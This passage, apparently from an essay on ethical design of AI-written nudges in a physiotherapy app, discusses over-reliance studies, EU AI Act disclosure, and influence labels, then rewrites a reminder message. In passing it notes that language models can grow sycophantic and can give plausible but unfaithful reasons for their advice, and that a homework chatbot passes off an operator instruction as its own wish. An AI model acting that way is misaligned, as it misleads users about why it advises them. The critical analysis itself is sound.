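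The app could also ask for the user's own view before giving its advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that judged its app by user ratings might therefore remove the feature that best protected users from wrong advice.

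Of these designs, asking first has the most support from both self-determination theorists and Kantians. But it can make a language model more sycophantic. The operator could reduce this risk by having the model produce its advice before it receives the user's answer. The model should then change the advice if the user reports a new fact, such as a doctor's instruction to rest, but not merely because she expresses a preference.

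### Labels that describe an influence

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The app's user would therefore know that an AI wrote the message she received, but not what the operator wanted from it.

Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues, in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, propose labels that describe the influence itself. They start from Klenk's definition of manipulation and distinguish four kinds of explanation that a system could attach to its output: informative, justificatory, causal and precautionary. An informative label might name the parts of a question that shaped the answer, or show that different wording would have changed it. A precautionary label might give the system's confidence as 85 per cent. In their example of a justificatory label, a homework chatbot declines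 to give a pupil the solution and explains that the aim is to help her work it out.

The proposal comes without a user test, so its effect on users' decisions is unknown. Petrocchi and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic problem that the system exerting the influence writes the label. A model that gives a plausible but unfaithful reason for its advice could describe its influence just as unfaithfully. The homework chatbot shows how easily this could happen. Its explanation sounds like a personal wish to help, but it paraphrases an instruction from the people who set it up, without telling the pupil so.

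For message E, the operator could avoid the problem by taking the label from its own records of why it chose the message and what it earns from each session, so a language model wouldn't be needed to infer them. The label would take almost no work to produce and a few seconds to read, but it might put off some users who might have benefited from the exercises. People tend to stop reading notices they see every day, so the operator might do better to show the label when a user first signs up and whenever she asks why she got a message.

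### Message E, rewritten

For the user who wants to play the cello again, the message could read:

"You told us you want to play the cello again. Ten minutes of wrist exercises a day help restore the movement you need, usually over about ten weeks. You may well find them boring. We earn money from each session you complete. Whether you do them today is up to you. If they hurt, or this reason doesn't apply to you, you can reply and a physiotherapist will look at your plan."

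The reason is true and concerns the goal she named. The estimate of ten weeks keeps her from giving up when she can open jars but can't yet play. She knows about the payments and can refuse or object. The operator should also add any strong reason against the exercises.

The new message is about twice as long as the old one, so it makes sense to send it at the start of the plan and after any change, and a plain reminder on other evenings. The invitation to reply creates more work than the extra length does. If the operator sent the message to 10,000 users and 1 per cent replied, a physiotherapist spending three minutes on each reply would need five hours.

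Wording alone can't achieve some of this. "A physiotherapist will look at your plan" is true only if the operator employs one and lets her change the plan. The way the operator chooses messages is even harder to fix through wording. The operator could test this message against nine others and keep it because it led to the most sessions. The user would read the same message, including the part about payments, until the operator found one that worked better and stopped mentioning the cello. To prevent that, the operator has to remove completion rates from the program that chooses which reasons to give the user, or at least use them only to choose between reasons that are equally relevant to the user.
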